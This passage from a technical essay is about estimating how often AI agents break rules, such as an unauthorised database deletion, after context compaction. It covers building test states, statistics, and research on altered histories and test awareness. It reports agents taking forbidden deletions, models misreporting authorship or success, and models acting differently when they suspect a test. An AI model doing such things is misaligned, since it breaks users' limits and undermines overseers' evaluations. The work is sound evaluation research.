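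Suppose each version gets 100 trials, with these results:

| Version | Trials with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Uncompacted control | 2 |
| Intact | 6 |
| Weakened | 30 |
| Absent | 50 |

The difference of 44 percentage points between absent and intact measures the effect of the missing words, because the two contexts are otherwise identical. The difference between intact and the uncompacted control measures the effect of compaction's other changes, such as the loss of the agent's earlier reasoning. That difference is 4 points here, which could easily be chance.

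To isolate compaction as a whole, the tester compares the control with unedited summaries, in whatever mixture the real summariser produces. If 70% keep the rule, 10% weaken it and 20% lose it, the expected failure rate is

0.70 × 0.06 + 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.172

or about 17%, compared with 2% for the control. Comparing the control with the absent version alone would give a difference of 48 points, which is the effect of a compaction that always loses the rule.

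It also helps to run a control in which the agent has never had the rule. In Chen's control, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took the forbidden action in 37% of episodes, compared with 59% after compaction. Chen suggests that a summary can make a pending task seem normal while leaving out the rule against it. But each condition had only 27 episodes, so the difference could be due to chance.

Deleting the rule from a finished history doesn't reliably create a control without the rule, because the agent may have repeated it while working. Wang and colleagues added the constraints to ConPACT's joined histories themselves, so they also had versions of those histories that had never contained the constraints.

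With those versions, they could calculate a measure they call effective retention:

(compliance after compaction − compliance with no rule) ÷ (compliance with the rule added after the summary − compliance with no rule)

A score of 1 means compaction preserved the rule's whole effect on behaviour, and 0 means it preserved none. In their free-response test, the model complied 32% of the time after compaction, 28% without the rule and 99.7% with the rule intact, so effective retention was about 0.06. The raw figure of 32% would be misleading, because the model complied almost as often without the rule.

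### Separating the summariser's failures from the agent's

An unauthorised deletion after compaction usually takes two failures. The summariser has to produce a bad state, and the agent has to misbehave in it. If B is the probability of a bad state and M is the probability that the agent misbehaves in one, the risk from bad states at a boundary is

B × M

In the inbox experiment, B was 0.75 and M was about 0.37, so the risk was about 0.28.

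This calculation assumes that every state gives the agent a chance to misbehave. If only one boundary in 20 is followed by a chance to delete records, the migration agent's failure rate falls from 17.2% to 0.172 × 0.05 = 0.0086, or just under 1% per boundary.

Measuring B and M separately reduces the number of agent runs needed to study rare failures. Suppose the summariser loses the rule 2% of the time. A tester who ran the agent after each of 600 real summaries would see about 12 bad states. The tester can instead check the 600 summaries without running the agent, then run 100 trials from states in which the rule is missing. If the agent deletes records in half of those trials, the estimated risk is 2% × 50%, or 1%. This takes 500 fewer agent runs and measures M much more precisely, because it uses 100 trials from bad states instead of about 12. The bad states in the trials need to resemble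 the ones the summariser produces.

The split can also show whether to improve the summariser or the agent. The table gives the full results of Chen's test in which models worked from one another's summaries. Each cell is the share of 15 episodes in which the agent broke a rule.

| Who wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
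| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failures. The summariser's role is well supported, since every agent did much better with GLM's summaries. But with DeepSeek's summaries, the failure rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent, so the choice of agent seems to matter too.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the tester runs 300 independent trials and sees no unauthorised deletions. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which 300 clean trials would happen only 5% of the time:

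(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 0.01, or 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.) If the agent failed 1% of the time at each of the migration's 35 boundaries, and the boundaries were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − 0.99^35 ≈ 0.30

So 300 clean trials are compatible with failures in 30% of migrations. Bringing that figure down to 5% would take about 2,050 clean trials.

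Trials that share a summary aren't independent. If a summary happens to state the rule clearly, all the trials that start from it will tend to go well. The effective number of trials is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × c)

where n is the total number of trials, m is the number from each summary, and c is how closely their results are correlated, from 0 to 1. With five trials from each of 60 summaries and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 100. The upper bound rises to 3% per boundary, which would mean failures in about 66% of migrations.

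Using many histories therefore gives a better estimate of how often real migrations fail than repeating a few. Running the agent to the tenth boundary in 300 separate histories, then testing ten steps from each, would cost about $157,000. Building each state by summarising a generated history ten times would reduce the total to about $4,500.

Comparing matched versions can take far fewer trials. If the true failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number needed for each version is about

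7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates in the example are right, distinguishing the absent version from the intact one takes only about a dozen trials each. The weakened version needs about 36, and comparing the intact version with the uncompacted control needs about 370.

### Building these states in Petri

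Petri is an open-source tool for automated audits like those in Anthropic's system card, in which an auditor model tests a target model. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a library of more than 170 scenarios, each running for up to 30 turns by default.

The auditor can write the target's system message, send it user messages and make up the results of its tool calls. It could therefore put a handwritten summary in the first user message and then simulate the database, without needing prefill. Petri can also prefill the target's replies, but Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri* notes that this is off by default because many frontier models no longer allow it.

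Petri has a compaction setting, but it applies to the auditor's context, not the target's. Even if it applied to the target, 30 turns at 2,000 tokens each would add only 60,000 tokens to the target's context, well short of the migration's threshold. A tester who wants real compaction can supply a custom target agent whose harness compacts its context. A custom agent could also work on a real copy of the database, which seems safer than relying on the auditor to keep 60 invented tables consistent.

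The add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the target inside Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI, with the harness's own system prompt and tool definitions. The auditor still makes up most of the tool results, and it can rewrite the context that the harness inserts before it reaches the target. The add-on could show whether a model follows a summary differently in Claude Code than in a simpler set-up, although the database would still be invented.

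Petri can also return the target to an earlier point in the conversation, so a tester can try several situations from one post-compaction state. But as Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains, the auditor remembers what happened in the abandoned branch and can adjust its approach. If the migration agent asks for approval, the auditor can go back and make deletion more tempting. This helps the auditor find failures, but the branches can't be used to estimate a failure rate because they aren't independent trials. To estimate that rate, the tester needs to run separate audits with a fixed script and count how many end with a deletion.

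## How closely a constructed state matches a reached one

If a tester copies a state exactly, how the state arose doesn't affect what the agent does next. The model keeps no memory between calls, so its next output depends only on its input and settings. *Slipstream* (2026) says that after a boundary, the agent works from the compacted state "as if it were the trajectory itself". Suppose one migration agent takes 6 hours to reach the tenth boundary, and a tester starts a second agent in a few seconds by loading an identical context and workspace into the same harness. Both agents have the same chance of deleting a customer record on the next step and every later one.

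A constructed state is identical to a reached one only if everything that could affect a later step matches. That includes the exact text of the rebuilt context, both databases, the files and their dates, any running programs, the clock, the way the user answers questions, and hidden data that the harness sends back to the model, such as OpenAI's encrypted items. If all of this matches, the agent can't detect the test. It may still suspect one, but it would be just as suspicious during the real job.

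*KVMem* (2026), a paper on running agents with very long histories on a consumer graphics card, points out that two different histories can also compact to the same text, and that the model then can't recover the difference from that text. Suppose one user approved removing duplicates from the test copy, and another approved removing them from the live database too. Both summaries might read "The user approved removing duplicates." If the workspaces also match, the two agents will delete live duplicates equally often, but only the first will be acting without approval. The tester therefore has to decide what the user approved before scoring any trials.

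### A bound on the difference in failure rates

Real migrations reach many different states. Even a single history can produce several, because a model that shortens a context by 90% to 99% may keep different things each time (*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, 2026). A tester who wants a realistic failure rate therefore needs a set of states that resembles the real set.

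Total variation distance measures how far apart two such sets are. Let P(s) be the probability that a real run reaches state s, and Q(s) the probability that the tester constructs it. The distance is

d = ½ × Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|

where the sum covers every possible state. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no states in common.

Suppose there are only three possible states. In real runs, the summary keeps the deletion rule 70% of the time, weakens it 10% of the time and loses it 20% of the time. In the tester's states, the rule is intact 75% of the time, weakened 10% of the time and absent 15% of the time. The distance is ½ × (0.05 + 0 + 0.05), or 0.05.

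Now let f(s) be the probability that the agent fails when it starts from state s. The real failure rate minus the test failure rate is

Σ (P(s) − Q(s)) × f(s)

The two failure rates can differ by at most d. The difference reaches d if the agent always fails in the states that are more common in reality and never fails in the others. If the agent fails in 2% of trials and d is 0.05, the real failure rate is between 0 and 7%. Over 35 independent boundaries, at least one failure would occur in 51% of migrations at a 2% rate and in 92% at a 7% rate.

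The bound is tighter if the agent's failure rate doesn't vary much between states. In the last section's invented results, the agent failed 6% of the time with the rule intact and 50% without it. The real and test rates could differ by at most 0.05 × 0.44, or 2.2 percentage points. The three-state example reaches that limit, with a real rate of 17.2% and a test rate of 15.0%.

Running more trials doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Even if the agent never failed in a million trials, a distance of 0.05 would still allow a real failure rate of 5%. For fewer than 5% of migrations to fail, the failure rate per boundary has to be below about 0.15%, so the distance would have to be below 0.0015.

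### Why testers compare features instead

Nobody can measure such a small distance between two sets of summaries. Suppose a 3,000-token summary has 100 places where the model could choose either of two wordings. That allows 2^100 different summaries, or about 10^30. If the tester collects 300 reached summaries and 300 constructed ones, probably no two will be the same. A direct calculation would then give a distance of 1, even if the same summariser wrote both sets from the same histories.

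The true distance can also be 1 for a trivial reason. If every reached summary has the heading "Done" and every constructed one has "Completed", the two sets have no texts in common. The bound then allows any failure rate from 0 to 100%, although the heading probably has no effect on whether the agent deletes records.

Testers therefore compare features of the states, such as whether the summary contains the rule, whether it contains a false approval, how long it is, and how many tables the agent has finished. In the three-state example, all summaries with an intact rule counted as the same state. Comparing features works only if the agent's behaviour depends on little else.

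Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020) make that condition precise in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*. They study how an agent that sees only part of its environment can plan well without using its entire history. An information state is a compressed history that predicts both the reward for each action and its own next value as well as the full history does. In one of their examples, someone inspects a machine from time to time. The machine's condition at the last inspection and the time since then form an information state, so the planner can ignore everything earlier.

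An approximate information state allows a small error in each prediction, ε for the reward and δ for the next value. To apply the idea to testing, the tester can replace the reward with failure and treat the agent, harness and workspace as one system. The chosen features then have to meet two conditions in every state:

- The features predict the chance of failure on the next step to within ε.
- The features predict the distribution of the next step's features to within a total variation distance of δ.

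If a trial lasts T steps or ends at the first failure, the error in the predicted failure rate is at most

T × ε + (T − 1) × δ

because each step can add an error of ε, and each step except the last can also pass on features that are wrong by δ. With both errors at 0.001 and trials of 20 steps, the total is 0.039. Two states with the same features could then differ in failure rate by up to about 8 percentage points, since each could be off by 4 in opposite directions. (Subramanian and colleagues define total variation distance as twice the usual value, which I have not done here.)

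These conditions cover every possible state, including ones nobody has collected, so a tester can disprove them but never fully confirm them. A single unlisted feature can be enough to break them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) came across one while studying whether models notice text inserted into their history (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*). When Inspect reloaded saved conversations, it added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags when judging who had written the messages, and removing them substantially changed the results. A tester who compared only rules, approvals and lengths would have treated the conversations with and without tags as identical.

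### Where constructed states go wrong

Handwritten summaries tend to be too tidy. In a real summary, the deletion rule might appear among column names, half-explained errors and notes on tables the agent finished hours ago. The agent may well follow the rule more often in a tidy summary, where it stands out.

A summary by another model can differ in content and style. In Chen's experiments, the choice of summariser greatly affected how often agents broke rules. Style seems to affect whether a model notices a change more than what it does next. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues had a different model rephrase inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models became much more likely to identify it as foreign, but no more likely overall to reject its conclusion. If the real harness uses a cheaper model to write summaries, the tester should use that model too.

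Some contradictions between the summary and the files are a deliberate part of the test, such as a summary that lists a contacts table as checked when 212 rows are missing. An accidental contradiction can make the agent look safer than it is. If the summary describes a rewritten import script but the workspace still has the original, the agent might stop to ask the user about the mismatch, and the tester could mistake this for caution about deleting records.

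Constructed workspaces can also lack the side effects of real work. Copying 41 tables over several hours leaves log entries, temporary files, saved versions of the code and files with different dates. If the tester loads all 41 tables at once, the database log shows a single bulk import from a minute ago. An agent looking for the missing rows would probably read that log. The tester can reproduce many of these side effects by running the real import scripts without the model, which takes computer time but no tokens.

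The message that restarts the agent can also make a constructed state differ from a reached one. If the real harness resumes without a new user message, adding "Continue." to the test introduces a difference, and the agent could take it as approval for whatever the summary lists as the next step.

Replacing an encrypted item with a readable summary also creates a different state, because the encrypted item may preserve some of the model's earlier reasoning.

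### One model in two harnesses

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, suggest how much difference preserved reasoning and compaction can make. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the same model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between calls and compacted long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

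The harness also changed the effect of another setting, the amount of reasoning the model does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Low effort made Astra much worse at these games in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter harness. Testing only the Standard harness would therefore miss that the effect depends on the harness.

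ARC Prize changed how it handled both reasoning and long conversations, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from compaction. The same is true of an earlier experiment in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

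The Decoder reported that ARC Prize responded that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. That is a good reason to rank models on a shared harness, but a tester who wants to predict how an agent will behave in deployment needs to test it in the harness it will use there.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-6.2 at 100%, but doesn't name the harness used for each. The GPT-5.6 score came from the official harness that discarded its reasoning, while the GPT-6 score matches the Provider Adapter result. Much of the apparent jump between those two models therefore came from the change of harness.

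These scores show the risk of building a state from readable text alone. If the real migration agent keeps its hidden reasoning, a test agent given only a summary has to work out the reasons for the earlier decisions again. However, the scores measure skill at games, so they don't show that changing the harness would have a similar effect on unauthorised deletions.

### Whether models notice an altered history

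Wang, Mahajan and colleagues measured detection and resistance, which are easy to confuse. Detection means that a model, when asked, correctly identifies text that someone else put into its history. Resistance means that the model moves away from what that text implies, whether or not it identifies the text.

The researchers started with 1,527 questions from GPT-5 about trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text supporting the other answer into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier turn.

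When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and it never flagged an unaltered history. With the prompt that worked best, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. Across models, detection was almost uncorrelated with resistance (0.08). When the insertion was a false earlier turn, Opus 4.5 resisted it without detecting it in 28% of cases, and detected it but went along with it in 4%. Asking an agent whether its history looks genuine would therefore miss many cases where an altered history changes what the agent does.

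A model may resist inserted text simply because the text goes against its ordinary preferences. Every model was far more likely to move away from inserted text that opposed its usual answer than from text that supported it. Suppose a tester inserts a turn in which the migration agent decides to delete records without asking. If the model would almost never write that turn itself, it may back away from the plan on the next step. The tester would then learn little about the states the model reaches through its own decisions.

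In longer histories, it's hard to interpret a model's claim that it didn't write something. Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of histories in which the earlier turns described seriously harmful actions. The researchers had no histories of that kind that Opus 4.5 had written itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly deny writing its own. False denials are a concern because Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful software repairs. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were instead biased toward claiming successful repairs.

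Models rarely mention inserted turns unprompted. Of 14 models simply asked to continue altered conversations, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the insertions, and they seldom did. In detection experiments, researchers usually tell the model what to look for, whereas an agent migrating a database gets no such warning. The prompt in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), for example, gives a 50% probability that researchers wrote the start of the response and lists signs such as an abrupt change of style.

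For a post-compaction state, the recent turns are probably a greater risk than the summary. In a real run, too, the summary enters the context as a separate block, so it doesn't have to read like one of the agent's ordinary turns. But the migration agent's rebuilt context includes its last five steps word for word, and the agent itself should produce those. The tester can build a history that stops five steps before the boundary, let the agent take those steps, and then compact. At Fable 5.2's price, this adds about $6 per state.

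### Whether models suspect a test

An agent may also suspect a test because of its situation, even if nobody has altered its history. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring this suspicion, notes that the suspicion can distort results in both directions. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or behave badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

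*SayDo* (2026) measured how often models voiced suspicion that they were being tested while advising on robots or controlling them. Among dangerous tasks with visible reasoning, models did so in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of closed-loop episodes, where the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Most of the suspicious episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely for a reliable estimate.

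DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suppose the suspicion caused this difference, and an agent suspected a test in 19% of trials. The measured rate of unsafe behaviour would be

0.81 × 39% + 0.19 × 24% ≈ 36%

instead of 39%. If it suspected a test in every trial, the measured rate would be 24%.

But suspicion may not be the cause, since an obviously dangerous task could make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a simulated evaluation, then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

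A tester should compare how often the agent suspects a test in reached and constructed states. If the migration agent mentions a possible test in 5% of trials from each, the constructed states raise no more suspicion than the reached ones. A rate of 5% from reached states and 30% from constructed ones suggests that something in the construction looks artificial.

### How to check the match

Published results can't settle whether constructed states give realistic failure rates. Agents that had lost a rule broke it about twice as often in the simulated jobs of Ying and colleagues as in the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied. But the models, rules and prompts also differed, and those differences alone may explain the gap.

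A validation study would vary only whether a state was reached or constructed. The tester runs many real migrations to a boundary and saves each state, then builds a counterpart for each with the same chosen features, such as the status of the rule, the number of finished tables and the number of missing rows. The counterparts have to be ready before anyone sees how the agent behaves from the reached states, or the tester could adjust them to fit. The same agent then continues from both sets, and the tester doesn't tell the person or program scoring the trials which set each trial started from.

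Constraint violations are the most important comparison, but the tester should compare them separately for each kind of state, because the totals can match by accident. In the earlier example, agents failed in 6% of trials with the rule intact, 30% with it weakened and 50% with it absent, or 17.2% overall. If the constructed states gave 12%, 30% and 29%, the same mixture of states would also give 17.2% overall, even though the constructed states greatly understated the effect of losing the rule.

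Ordinary actions provide more data because every trial contains some. The tester can count how often the agent repeats the row check, opens the import script, redoes finished work or asks the user a question. If agents in constructed states spend their first three steps inspecting the workspace and agents in reached states don't, the states differ in a way the chosen features don't capture.

The tester can also train a classifier to tell reached states from constructed ones. If it sees equal numbers of each, the best accuracy any classifier can achieve is

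½ + d/2

where d is the total variation distance. An accuracy of 90% therefore means that the distance is at least 0.8. A distance of 0.05 would limit even a perfect classifier to 52.5%. A classifier that does no better than guessing isn't proof of a small distance, however, since a better one might succeed. The tester should train and score it on different migrations, so that it can't simply memorise which project each state came from.

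A classifier that can tell constructed states from reached ones may be relying on a difference that has no effect on the agent, such as a heading. The tester can find out what the classifier relies on, remove that difference and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. A second classifier that reads only the agent's later actions is more informative, because it can succeed only if the two sets of states lead to different behaviour.

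### What the results would justify

Suppose the tester runs 60 migrations to the first boundary, at about $53 each in input tokens, then runs five trials from each reached state and five from its constructed counterpart. The agent breaks the rule in 17% of trials from the reached states and 14% from the constructed ones. If the correlation between trials from the same state is 0.5, the 300 trials on each side provide about as much information as 100 independent trials. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −7 to 13.

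That result doesn't show that the two sets are equivalent, even though the difference isn't statistically significant. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 1,120 independent trials in each set. With one trial per migration, reaching that many states would cost about $59,000 at the first boundary and $580,000 at the tenth. It makes sense to choose the largest acceptable difference before starting.

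| Result | Reasonable use of the constructed states |
|---|---|
| Violation rates clearly differ | Finding out whether a failure can happen |
| Violation rates agree closely, but a classifier can tell the states apart | Estimating failure rates for the same model, harness and kind of job |
| Violation rates agree closely, and several classifiers do no better than chance | The same estimates, with more confidence in similar states that the study didn't include |
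| Actions agree, but violations are too rare to compare | Searching for failures, without estimating their real rate |

If the tester only wants to know whether the rule matters, removing it has to increase deletions in both reached and constructed states, but the deletion rates don't have to match. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that any of these conclusions could stop being true after a change of model or harness.

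Wang, Mahajan and colleagues carried out one part of such a study by asking models to distinguish original assistant turns from replacements in 2,772 items based on public conversations. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen replaced turn as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original 80% of the time. For a given distance d, the highest possible AUROC is ½ + d − d²/2, so the distance between the two sets of turns was at least 0.37. If the distance were exactly 0.37, a 2% failure rate in a test could correspond to a real rate as high as 39%.

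The experiment doesn't show how much behaviour would differ. It measured whether models could spot replacements, not whether they broke more rules after them. The originals also came from public datasets rather than from the models being tested, and the conversations had no summaries or workspaces.

Construction saves the most effort when a state is rare, but rare states are also the hardest to validate because there are few reached examples to compare them with. If a company runs 1,000 migrations that cross 35,000 boundaries in total, and saves the state at each one, a fault that occurs at one boundary in 5,000 will give it about seven reached examples. Seven are too few to confirm a precise failure rate, but they can reveal a large error in the rate measured from constructed states. For example, if the agent deletes records in half of the trials from constructed states, and the same rate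 holds for reached states, there is less than a 1% chance that it would delete nothing in seven trials, one from each reached state.
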